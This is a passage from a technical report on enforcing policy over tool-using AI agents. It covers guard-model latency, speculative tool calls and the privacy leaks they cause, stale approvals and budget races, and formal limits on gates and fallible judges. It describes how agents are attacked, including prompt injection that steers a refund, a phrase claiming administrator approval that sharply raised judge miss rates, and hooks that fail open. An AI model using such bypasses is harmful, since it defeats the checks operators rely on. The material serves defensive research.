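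Few calls will match an earlier one if the guard model reads the whole conversation, because the conversation grows with every turn. Caching verdicts therefore suits narrower questions, such as whether a web address is on a list of unsafe sites. A server can also reuse its processing of a fixed preamble, as Uber's does, and still produce a new verdict for each call.

### Running a check alongside other work

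If a check and another step run at the same time, the agent waits only for the slower of the two. For example, if a guard model needs 0.6 seconds to examine a customer's message and the agent's model needs 4 seconds to respond, running them together means the check adds no delay.

OpenAI's guide to guardrails recommends running the check before the main agent when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and in parallel when lower latency matters more than avoiding wasted work. When both run in parallel, the agent may already have called a tool by the time the check fails. To prevent this, the operator can let the model start work but hold its first tool call until the check on the message finishes.

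OpenAI's agent software has separate guardrails for individual tool calls. According to OpenAI's documentation, they apply only to functions that the developer defines as tools, not to the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer or applying patches. A shop that gives its reporting agent the built-in shell tool needs another enforcer for that tool.

The enforcer can also fetch facts while the model is writing. The Open Agent Passport takes about 20 of its 53 milliseconds to fetch the agent's passport, and it could do this during the 4 seconds the model takes to write. This is safe because looking up the enforcer's own records doesn't carry out the agent's action, but the enforcer needs to make sure the facts are still current when it decides.

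The check can also run at the same time as the tool. If the tool takes 0.5 seconds and the guard model takes 0.6, running them together takes 0.6 seconds instead of 1.1, which saves 10 seconds over 20 calls. But the tool then starts before the guard model has approved the call, so a refund may already have gone out by the time the guard model rejects it.

### Starting tools before the model asks for them

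Speculative tool calling goes further and starts a tool before the agent's model has finished asking for it. A smaller model guesses the next call, the tool runs, and the agent uses the result if the guess was right. Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, calculate the speedup as:

speedup = (G + T) / (α × max(G, g + T) + (1 − α) × (G + T))

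G is the main model's time, g is the smaller model's time, T is the tool's time, and α is the share of correct guesses. The speedup is always below 2, because a correct guess can at best let the main model and the tool run at the same time, which saves the shorter of their two times. It comes close to 2 only when the guesses are fast and accurate and the tool takes about as long as the main model.

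In the worked example, suppose the smaller model takes half a second and guesses the tool call correctly half the time. A correct guess shortens a turn from 4.5 to 4 seconds, so the task takes 85 seconds instead of 90. Speculation could save more if the guard model also checked the guessed call early. With a 0.6-second check, the task would take 91 seconds instead of 102. The guard model would have to check the wrong guesses too, because those calls also reach real tools.

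The time saved depends more on which calls the smaller model guesses correctly than on how many. Chen and colleagues examined 1,921 recorded runs of coding agents and found that the 17 per cent of calls that lasted at least a second accounted for 97 per cent of tool time. Correctly guessing all the other calls would hide only 3 per cent of that time.

Nichols and colleagues limit their method to tools that use few resources and neither need nor change stored state. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) let read-only tools start early, even while a customer is still speaking. A tool that changes data has to wait until the customer has finished and the model has stopped revising its plan. They report that agents using large cloud models ran 1.3 to 1.7 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. People classify the tools by hand, so someone could mistakenly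 label a look-up tool that also updates a record as read-only, which would let it start early.

TomasuLLM allows some actions that change files, because it runs each one in an isolated copy of the workspace. The changes stay in the copy until the main model requests the same action. The system then tests four conditions before it accepts the result:

- The requested action is the same as the one it ran.
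- Nothing that the action read has changed since.
- The recorded output is complete and in the expected form.
- The changes can still take effect in the real workspace.

If any condition fails, the system discards the copy and runs the action normally. Yu and colleagues sampled 4,010 of these decisions and found no wrongly accepted result. On three sets of coding tasks, the agent worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast with TomasuLLM as without it. Preparing a copy takes 0.08 seconds for a read and 3 to 5.5 seconds for an action that needs its own copy of the data, so isolating the data is worthwhile only for slow tools.

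The four conditions show that an early result is correct, but not that the policy allows the action. An enforcer could add its verdict as a fifth condition, and a slow guard model could then check the action while the tool runs in the copy. A rejected action would not change the real workspace.

A payment can't be tried out in an isolated copy. TomasuLLM blocks network messages from its isolated copies and holds service restarts and final submissions until their turn. A refund belongs in the same group, because discarding a copy of the shop's files wouldn't bring the money back. Even an action that the shop can formally reverse may be unsuitable for running before the check finishes. If the check refuses a gift card after the shop has issued it, the shop could cancel the card, but the customer may already have spent it.

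AOSPEC uses a stricter test, accepting an early result only if the action is the same and no file in the workspace has changed. It reduced running time by 11.8 per cent with a slow model and 32.5 per cent with a very fast one. Chen and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs, so savings for a live agent may differ.

### What a discarded read reveals

A call that only reads data can still send information to the service that answers it. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. To save time, the agent also searches for free apartments, eviction law and personal loans. It discards those results, but the outside services have already recorded the searches, which suggest that the user may be facing eviction and short of money. The researchers refer to such abandoned requests as ghost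 tool calls.

To define the leak, they compare S, all the calls the agent issued, with C, the calls whose results it used. If O(S) is what an outside service records, and O(C) is what it would have recorded without speculation, the extra exposure is:

Δ = O(S) \ O(C)

The backslash means "what is in the first but not the second". The agent cannot shrink Δ after choosing its plan, because the service already holds the record. A read-only rule doesn't help either, because the search terms reveal the topic.

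The researchers tested this on 30 hand-written tasks. They gave a language model the record that an outside service would have and asked it to pick the user's sensitive topic from a list.

| How the agent handles speculative calls | Topics identified |
|---|---|
| Makes none | 44% |
| Sends them all | 97% |
| Sends only reads, or only calls to approved tools | 97% |
| Sends them all and cleans the log afterwards | 97% |
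| Replaces sensitive search terms with general ones before sending | 53% |
| Uses a local substitute for the outside service | 42% |

The agent's final plan was fixed in these tasks, so the speculative calls caused the increase from 44 to 97 per cent. In a larger test with 150 tasks and 150 possible topics, the model identified far fewer topics, but rewriting and local substitutes again worked best. These defences depend on correct labels for sensitive information. The prototype automatically labelled search terms poorly, with an F1 score of 0.10, so its results don't guarantee privacy in a real system.

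Speculation saved little time in comparison, reducing the median running time by 5.4 per cent with one search tool and by 12.3 per cent when at least three calls ran at once. The shop has little reason to accept this exposure for calls to outside companies. A speculative look-up in its own order database is less risky, but the enforcer must still approve it first, or the agent could read another customer's order.

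### Time limits on checks

Without a time limit, one stuck check can hold up a task indefinitely. A 2-second limit would cap the added delay at 40 seconds over 20 calls, not counting refusals.

If the enforcer fails closed, a time limit that is too short causes unnecessary refusals. With the limit set at the p99 check time, 18 per cent of 20-call tasks would have at least one call refused only because its check was slow, and each refusal could add another 4-second model response. If the enforcer fails open, those same tasks would each contain at least one unchecked call.

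Anthropic's instructions for hooks in Claude Code, its coding agent, describe an optional time limit after which Claude Code cancels the hook's command. Cancelling the command doesn't necessarily block the tool call. When a hook's command ends, it returns a number called an exit code. According to the instructions, code 2 blocks the tool call, while other error codes do not. A Python script that crashes normally exits with code 1, so a guardrail that crashed this way would let the call through.

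Hooks that depend on a network have a similar weakness. A guide by The Prompt Shelf, a third-party site, explains that Claude Code continues if a hook's web request times out or returns an error, or if the server that should make the decision is disconnected. The guide warns against relying on a hook that calls a tool server for any policy that must hold during a network failure.

OpenAI's approval feature pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the call, so the call doesn't go ahead if nobody answers. This is safe for a refund, but the customer may wait a long time. For automated checks, OpenAI's Guardrails library has a setting that raises an exception if a guardrail fails to run properly. The operator's program still has to treat that exception as a refusal rather than log it and continue.

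An operator can make a Claude Code hook fail closed on a slow check by giving the check a shorter time limit than the hook's. If the hook's limit is 10 seconds, the script can stop waiting for the guard model after 2 seconds and exit with code 2. It should also catch its own errors and exit with the same code. The response to a timeout can also vary by tool. For example, the shop could allow a look-up of the customer's own order under a fixed rule, but hold a refund for a member of staff.

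## Approvals that are out of date when the action happens

A refund that waits for a member of staff may no longer be valid when the shop pays it, because a colleague could have refunded the same order from another screen in the meantime. The enforcer's approval was correct when it read the order record, but it is stale by the time the shop pays. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can happen even when the enforcer has the latest rules, because the facts can change after the check.

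### How long the gap lasts

The gap begins when the enforcer, or an earlier tool call whose result it stored, reads a fact. It ends when the action takes effect:

gap = time in storage + rest of the check + wait for approval + tool time

Suppose an event that would reverse the verdict happens once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of one during a gap of t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/3600). If the tool takes half a second, the chances are:

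| Check | Gap | Chance that the verdict is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, fresh facts | 0.5 s | 0.014% |
| Guard model taking 0.6 s, fresh facts | 1.1 s | 0.03% |
| Fixed rule, fact stored a minute earlier | 60.5 s | 1.7% |
| Five-minute wait for a person | 300.5 s | 8% |

A rule that runs in microseconds can therefore leave a longer gap between reading the facts and acting on them than a guard model does, if the rule uses older facts. Reusing a cached verdict also lengthens the gap, because the verdict is based on older facts. The assumption that changes happen at random times is also optimistic. Two agents may be changing the same order at once because the customer complained twice, and an attacker can time a change to fall within the gap.

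What an agent reads can also be out of date by the time it acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and don't involve prompt injection. In 56 of them, one call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. In the messaging tasks, the average gap between two such calls was 1.70 seconds. Combining each pair into a single tool, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result, cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Even with two further defences, the share of runs with such a flaw fell only from 12 to 8 per cent.

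*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on approvals that are out of date when an agent acts. One shows that a web page can change after a browser agent plans an action but before it acts.

### Two approvals against one budget

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each request a 1-credit transfer at about the same time.

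| Step | Transfer A | Transfer B | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allow | | 9 |
| 2 | | Check: 9 + 1 ≤ 10, so allow | 9 |
| 3 | Transfer takes effect | | 10 |
| 4 | | Transfer takes effect | 11 |

Both checks apply the rule correctly to the total they read. A database that looks only for conflicting changes to accounts would find none, because A takes money from Alice's account and B takes it from Bob's. The conflict is in the team's total, which both decisions depend on.

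Peng and Wu require the result to match some order in which the transfers run one at a time, with each decision based on the state just before that transfer takes effect. One transfer then goes through and the other fails, because 10 + 1 is over the limit.

Their prototype, MasuGate, has two ways to meet the condition:

- **Checking and committing in one step.** MasuGate locks the team's budget, evaluates the rule, makes the transfer and releases the lock. Transfer B has to wait for the lock. When B's check runs, the total is already 10, so MasuGate refuses it.
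- **Reserving.** When MasuGate approves A, it immediately subtracts A's credit from the amount available. B's check then finds nothing left, even if A's transfer hasn't happened yet. If A falls through, MasuGate returns the credit.

Dogwood's running totals count requests instead of completed calls for a similar reason.

In a larger test, 256 transfer requests competed for a budget that covered only 50. Without coordination, 79.4 transfers went through on average. When the Cedar engine made the decisions using a total supplied by the caller, 80.8 went through. Both MasuGate modes allowed exactly 50.

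The researchers also ran a scripted purchasing workflow, without a language model, to test Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. With the toolkit, the workflow completed an average of 71.6 orders per run, 12.6 of which relied on stale approvals. The toolkit enforced its own daily cost limit correctly because it checks and charges that budget in one step. The stale approvals concerned team budgets and stock levels, which were in a separate database. With MasuGate, the workflow completed an average of 70.6 orders per run, all of them valid.

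Locking reduces throughput, by an amount that depends on how much the system locks. Peng and Wu ran 512 transfers over 16 separate budgets. With one lock for the whole system, it handled about 102 transfers a second when they involved no extra work, or 9.8 milliseconds each. When each transfer held the lock for another 10 milliseconds, throughput fell to 52.7 a second, close to what adding the two times predicts. MasuGate's transactions lock only the relevant budget, so transfers from other budgets can continue. They handled 88.9 transfers a second without the extra work and 86.4 with it. Reservations were slower because of the bookkeeping, at about 64 a second with the extra work.

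These figures come from the researchers' own prototype. They compare several safe methods with each other but not with an unprotected system, so they don't show the full overhead of protection.

### When a person approves too late

Human review extends the gap between the check and the action from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose transfer A needs a manager's approval and enters review when the team has spent 9 credits. During the review, transfer B goes through and the total reaches 10. If the system pays A once the manager approves it, without checking the total again, the total reaches 11.

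Peng and Wu tested four ways to handle approvals that go out of date before the action happens. In their test, one transfer waited one second for approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one competing for the same budget were attempted.

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Transfer awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the approval | 0 of 16 | Waits | Goes through |
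| Check again after the approval | 16 of 16 | Goes through | Refused |
| Lock only this budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then refused | Goes through |
| Reserve the credit | 16 of 16 | Refused at once | Goes through |

Checking again keeps spending within the limit but can waste the manager's time. In a busier test, with 64 teams and a tenth of transfers needing approval, every approval was out of date by the time it arrived. Budget locks and reservations kept all the approvals valid but delayed unrelated transfers. During the one-second wait, 7.5 per cent of unrelated transfers finished with locks and 12.4 per cent with reservations, compared with 18 per cent when MasuGate checked again. Much of this delay came from queues in the prototype. A five-minute review would also tie up the reserved money for five minutes, even if the manager then said no.

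The same failure can destroy work in a shared file. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a live run in which one agent session requested approval to write to a file, and another session saved a newer version before the approval arrived. The system then carried out the first write and overwrote the newer version. It had checked the user, the path, the type of operation and the permission, but not whether the file had changed. Only one live run tested this case, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

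The researchers then tied each approval to the version of the file the approver had considered. In 300 constructed cases, the system refused all 160 outdated writes and carried out all 140 valid ones.

### Approvals that expire as a system changes

An operator can lock a budget between approval and action, but can't stop the radio interference around a wireless network from changing in that time. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies this kind of problem in five simulated self-adaptive systems, which monitor themselves and adjust their own settings. One of them, DeltaIoT, is a network of wireless sensors whose controller adjusts the settings of each radio link. The others manage cloud resources, repair an online marketplace, switch between image-recognition models and assign jobs to servers.

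In each simulation, a fixed program judged whether the controller's proposed action was acceptable. It then judged the same action again using the state recorded up to ten steps later. For DeltaIoT, packet loss (the share of messages that fail to arrive) had to be at most 10 per cent. The researchers convert a delay into steps like this:

steps late = ⌈delay / time between control steps⌉

The brackets mean "round up". If a system updates every 0.25 seconds, an action that takes effect 2 seconds after the reading is eight steps late.

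The effect of longer delays varied by system. In DeltaIoT and the cloud system, about 48 per cent of verdicts had changed after one step, and further delay made little difference. In the marketplace, the share rose from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. In the other two systems, the share also varied little with delay. These figures include refusals that would have become approvals. A somewhat faster guardrail would therefore help the marketplace but probably do little for DeltaIoT unless it finished within one step.

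To limit the damage, Shraga and colleagues propose a Freshness-Bounded Shield, which gives each approval an expiry time:

steps until expiry = distance from the limit / recent average change per step

If DeltaIoT's packet loss is 6 per cent against a limit of 10 per cent, and has recently changed by about 1 percentage point per step, an approval lasts (10 − 6) / 1 = 4 steps. If the action would be eight steps late, the approval will have expired, so the shield applies a fallback chosen for that system. The rate of change is an average that gives more weight to recent changes, and the formula caps the approval's lifetime, so a reading that briefly stops changing can't produce an approval that never expires.

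The table shows how many approvals had become wrong after eight steps. It counts only approvals that were correct when given and, where the shield was used, that it let through.

| System | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network (DeltaIoT) | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud resources (SimTune) | 24.7% | 0% |
| Marketplace (mRUBiS) | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Image recognition (Switch) | 6.8% | 0% |
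| Job assignment (SimDex) | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A shield could also score well here by blocking almost everything. The researchers report the shield's effect on performance only for DeltaIoT, where the average reward was −960 with or without it. Rejecting every approval older than a fixed age reduced the reward to −1,200. The fallback has to be safe too, and doing nothing or keeping the current setting isn't always safe. The shield can fail if the state changes suddenly, because it relies on the near future resembling the recent past.

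The fixed program supplied the approvals in these tests, and the researchers did not test the shield with a language-model judge. They separately asked four language models to judge DeltaIoT's actions: Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (1 billion), Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini. After eight steps, 11.5 to 36.8 per cent of approvals were wrong, depending on the model. Some may have been wrong from the start, so these figures don't isolate the effect of delay.

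The sensor network's percentages don't carry over to an agent that calls tools, because the network's state changes continuously, while a shop's order usually stays the same until somebody acts on it. Packet loss also approaches its limit gradually, so the remaining distance can be measured, but an order goes from "not refunded" to "refunded" in one step. A budget is somewhere in between. If a team has $600 left and spends $5 a minute, the formula makes an approval valid for two hours, but a single $700 purchase would exceed the budget immediately. An agent's approval also needs a rule for when it stops being valid, and its age should be counted from when the facts were read, not from when the verdict was given.

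### Rejecting whenever something has changed

A simple remedy for data in a database is to give each record a version number that increases with every change. The system then refuses an action if the number has changed since the check. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, show the drawback with a refund. An agent proposes to refund £80 for a defective item, under a limit of £100, and one of these changes happens before the payment:

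| Change | Version check | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Refuse | Update the name and pay |
| The limit falls to £90 | Refuse | Pay |
| The limit falls to £50 | Refuse | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Refuse | Block |
| Staff correct the record to "not defective" | Refuse | Reconsider the request |

The ATR system stores the conditions that justified the action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. With 4,093 recorded facts, this took 9.3 microseconds, compared with about 2.6 milliseconds to check everything. Neither figure includes the time needed to fetch current facts over a network. ATR gave the intended response in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeat only 15 cases, and the developers wrote the conditions themselves.

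Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often a version check blocks harmless actions. They ran 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. For each operation, they paired changes that made the action unsafe with changes that did not. For example, an agent is about to release a data snapshot that has passed validation when another program either marks the validation as failed or merely updates an audit field. Either change raises the version number from 17 to 18.

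If a method left a gap between the check and the write, the researchers timed these changes to fall in that gap. They tested each method on 3,520 decisions, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, all decisions | Blocked, harmless changes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
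| Refuse if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Refuse if this record's version has changed | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Test the safety conditions within the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction (the database detects conflicts and the system retries) | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Ask a separate permission service, then write | 9.1% | 0% | 0.32 ms |

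Refusing to act after any change prevented every unsafe write but also blocked every action that followed a harmless change. A check on the record's own version blocked 80 per cent of these harmless cases. Testing the actual conditions blocked none of them and took only 0.09 milliseconds longer than the version check. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so a real system's rate of needless blocks would depend on its traffic. In a separate test with 16 programs making changes at random times, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when 70 per cent were harmless.

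However, the researchers also tried five hazards that the conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the condition test let all five through. The version check stopped three of them because they changed the record. Hazards recorded in other tables, such as a used-up quota, got past both checks. A version check may therefore be the better choice for an operation with serious consequences and few harmless updates.

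The safety of a version check also depends on whether the agent or the system supplies the version number. When Zheng and colleagues used the version that the agent wrote in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its requests, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version. No unsafe writes occurred when the system used the version it had saved when the agent read the record.

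The explanation an agent receives after a block affects whether it tries again. The tests used four small open models in cases where retrying was never safe. The agents retried after 48.2 per cent of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried after 1.6 per cent when they received the current data and the specific condition that had failed.

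### What each remedy needs from the tool

The remedies differ in how much of the gap they close and in what the tool, or the database behind it, has to support.

| Remedy | Gap that remains | What the tool or database must do |
|---|---|---|
| Check again just before the action | From the new check until the action takes effect | Let the enforcer read the current state |
| Compare versions within the action | None for the records it compares | Refuse the action if a version has changed |
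| Test conditions within the action | None for conditions that the same step can test | Refuse the action if a condition is false |
| Lock | None if every program that changes the data respects the lock | Make other changes wait |
| Reserve | None for the reserved amount | Set aside part of the budget or stock |
| Let approvals expire | From the reading until the action takes effect | Nothing, but the operator needs a safe fallback |

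Checking again is the easiest to add, and it works well against accidents. When Zheng and colleagues let changes arrive at random, at most 0.2 per cent of attempts led to unsafe writes with a separate check immediately before the write. The 45.5 per cent in the table came from changes timed to fall between the check and the write, which an attacker might also manage. Expiry requires even less support from the tool, but a fixed time limit is hard to choose for human approvals. Zhang, Jing and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects careful reviews, while a long one still leaves time for somebody else to make a quick edit.

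Closing the gap completely requires the tool to run its own check, which protects only what it covers. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a refund limit stored outside the order database. If the limit changes, the order's version number stays the same, so a version check on the order lets the refund through. The separate permission service in the PostgreSQL tests failed in this way when somebody withdrew a permission after the service had answered.

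Locks can also protect an action that depends on data in another table. Zheng and colleagues tested deleting a file while another program was adding a reference to it. A condition that checked the table of references missed the new one in all 100 trials, because the other program had not yet committed it when the deletion began. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, no unsafe deletions occurred, and the median time for a deletion without competition rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

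A refund is harder to protect because the money moves through a payment company's system, which can't normally join a transaction in the shop's database. Peng and Wu outline a solution but haven't built it. The shop would first mark the order as "refund in progress" in its own database, which would block any other refund. It would then send the payment request with a unique identifier, so that a retry could not pay twice if the payment company recognises repeated identifiers. If no answer came back, the shop would keep the mark until it found out whether the refund had gone through. Every refund would have to use this process, because staff who issued one directly on the payment company's website would bypass the mark.

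## Policies that cannot be fixed in advance

Rechecking a fact just before a payment helps only if the shop knew in advance which fact to check. Some permissions depend on what a customer meant, on the current task, or on something the agent reads during the task. Ray's preprint sets out what an enforcer can guarantee when its conditions are exact, and how those guarantees weaken when the conditions are inexact.

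### What an exact gate can enforce

Ray's first theorem concerns an enforcer, which Ray calls a gate, that decides on each call before it takes effect and whose predicates always evaluate correctly. The gate must be sound, meaning the calls it allows never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning it changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply.

A deterministic gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety policy, meaning that every violation happens at a definite point, and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish acceptable sequences of calls from forbidden ones. In Ray's model, this memory consists of a finite set of states, a few stored values and some counters.

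The shop's refund rule passes both tests if its conditions are exact. One state records that the customer has logged in, and a stored value holds the customer's ID. A counter for each customer and day can enforce a $500 refund limit if a trusted clock supplies the date.

The theorem covers every sequence of proposals, including one that an attacker dictates. If hidden instructions made the agent repeatedly propose a refund to a stranger's card, an exact gate would refuse every time. An attacker who steers the agent can get past such a gate only if they can also influence the facts or text that the gate relies on.

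When effects are irreversible, the gate cannot enforce a policy such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", though an edit automaton could by holding each refund until the confirmation came. The shop could instead require the confirmation before the refund, which would make this a safety policy. Ray proves that letting the gate substitute one call for another, such as a refund to the original card, does not increase the range of policies it can enforce, though it can make a refusal less disruptive.

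### Analysing rules about unlimited data

Order numbers and amounts have no fixed upper limit, and the shop may serve any number of customers. A gate can handle this by keeping a record for each customer, but the rules become harder to analyse before deployment. It may even be impossible, in general, to determine whether a rule can ever block anything.

Ray shows that no algorithm can answer it for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and trigger a different step when they reach zero. Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so the shop could write a rule that fires only if a certain program eventually stops. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

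An algorithm does exist for a more limited language, in which counters only rise, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and each customer's record stays separate. The daily limit of $500 can be written in this language. All totals above $500 have the same effect, so the analysis has to consider only a finite number of values. It also has to check only one customer, because the records are separate.

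A rule that an order's total refunds may not exceed its total payments is outside the language because it compares two running totals. The gate could still enforce the rule, and the shop would lose only the assurance that an analyser can always determine whether it ever fires.

### When a condition needs a fallible judge

A guard model that judges whether a customer has consented sometimes misses an improper refund and sometimes blocks a proper one. Ray's second theorem shows that these errors trade off against each other. If the information available to the guard model and the mix of cases stay the same, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and no other prompt, threshold or combination of models can get below it.

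The shop can improve the best possible result only by giving the judge more information, such as the whole conversation instead of the last message, though a particular model may still use it badly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases built from AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair had the same call and the same instruction behind it, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from text returned by a tool in the other.

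A judge that is given only the call can do no better than chance here. When Ray also supplied the source of the instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised case as riskier in 96.7 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 56.1 per cent, and a half-billion-parameter model stayed at 50 per cent.

Even a low miss rate adds up over a conversation. If every one of H attempts is improper and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

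risk = 1 − (1 − miss rate)ᴴ

With a miss rate of 5 per cent and ten attempts, the risk is 40 per cent.

The shop can choose a blocking threshold that keeps this risk below a target δ. It first collects n examples of improper refunds and has the judge give each a risk score. It then sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores, where:

k = ⌊(n + 1) × δ / H⌋

The brackets mean "round down". The gate blocks any call that scores at or above the threshold. Ray proves that the chance of an unsafe conversation is then at most δ, averaged over the possible sets of examples. The proof holds for any distribution of scores, but the examples have to be representative of the improper refunds that the gate will check later.

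If k is 0, the gate has to block everything. For a target of 5 per cent over ten attempts, this happens when there are fewer than 199 examples. The shop could calibrate on whole conversations instead, which removes H from the formula and lowers the minimum to 19 conversations, but those conversations would have to be representative of future ones.

Ray had 23 judges score 97 legitimate tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. With a target of 5 per cent, there were too few attack examples, and every judge's gate blocked everything. With a target of 10 per cent, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of legitimate tasks. The judges read only short written instructions, so a guard model that reads a whole conversation might do better or worse.

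### How refusals change the agent's behaviour

The formulas above assume that a refusal has no effect on what the agent proposes next. Ray uses a small example to show why one can't determine a gate's negative effects from recordings of an unguarded agent.

Suppose two shops have identical recordings, one proposed refund in ten is improper, and the judge's scores carry no information. To be completely safe, both shops have to block every refund. In the first shop, the conversation ends after a refusal, so the gate blocks an average of 0.9 legitimate refunds per conversation. In the second, the agent responds to a refusal by proposing a gift card, which is also improper one time in ten. The gate has to block that too, so it blocks an average of 1.8 legitimate proposals per conversation. The recordings contain no refusals, so they can't be used to tell the two shops apart.

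If the shop could describe the agent's reactions in a finite model, it could calculate the best strategy. In Ray's two-step example, with a risk limit of 5 per cent, a gate that used earlier scores blocked 0.551 legitimate calls per episode, compared with 1.137 for a gate with a fixed threshold. Nobody has such a model for a real agent, so the practical option is to run the agent with the gate in place.

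Ray did this with a local model as the agent in 949 AgentDojo episodes, comparing two gates with no gate:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Seven billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| Three billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge stopped nearly all the attacks by blocking most calls. The larger judge's effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the latter 22 as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next, though ordinary variation between runs could explain some of them.

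### Attacks on the judge

An attacker can't argue with a date comparison, but can add text that the judge reads. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause within some limit, such as a maximum number of added words. Ray proves that the risk for a whole conversation is then at most:

δ + H × η

With δ at 5 per cent, H at ten attempts and η at 2 per cent, the guarantee weakens from 5 to 25 per cent. The shop can restore it by calibrating each call to a stricter target, δ/H − η, but only if η is below δ/H. Here δ/H is 0.5 per cent, so the shop cannot restore the guarantee against an attacker who can raise the miss rate by 2 points.

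Actual judges appear far more vulnerable than this. Ray added a short phrase to each of the 35 attack goals, claiming that an administrator had already approved it. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Ray tried only one phrase at one threshold, so a determined attacker might do better.

### A new policy for each request

A fixed rule can't forbid an agent from changing delivery addresses, because some customers may ask for that. But a customer who asks for a refund on a kettle has given the agent no reason to change one. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues, handles this by writing a policy for each user request. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a language model turns the request into rules about tools and arguments and updates them as the task proceeds. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the current rules.

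In the kettle example, Progent's model might permit only order look-ups and a refund. Each check remains deterministic, but the policy now depends on a model that runs while the customer waits. The model runs at the start of the task and at each update instead of at every call, so Progent should usually add less delay than a guard model of the same size and speed.

According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers report that policies written by hand reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 per cent to zero. With model-written policies, the rate was 1.0 per cent, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

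Yu and colleagues ran Progent themselves on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own NOMOS gate and with AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the tools the agent may use for each task. Each row of this table covers 288 attack cases and 48 runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
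| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, fixed rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Both defences that set permissions for each task prevented a good deal of legitimate work. The comparison favours NOMOS in several ways, however:

- Progent's public code doesn't include the hand-written policies, so Yu and colleagues could test only the automatic version.
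- The same open model with 26 billion parameters acted as the agent and wrote Progent's policies. A stronger model might have written better ones.
- NOMOS had a one-page banking policy to work from, while Progent had only the user's request. Yu and colleagues wrote that page themselves and revised it after studying runs without attacks.

The 48 runs without an attack cover only 16 tasks. The drop from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent with Progent is statistically significant, but the gap between Progent and NOMOS in that column could be due to chance.

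### Paying a bill that the user hasn't read

Twelve of the sixteen attacks that succeeded against Progent came from two tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month", and in the other, to pay the bill in a certain file. The other four came from refund tasks in which the user asks the agent to "send them the difference". None of these requests includes the recipient's account number, so a policy based on the request alone can't restrict the recipient, and the attacker's account passes the check.

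NOMOS has a fixed rule that permits payments only to recipients whom the user named or has paid before. In the same tasks, the agent tried 37 times to pay the attacker, and the gate blocked every attempt. But in the task with the bill file, the legitimate account number also appears only in the file, so the gate blocked the legitimate payment too.

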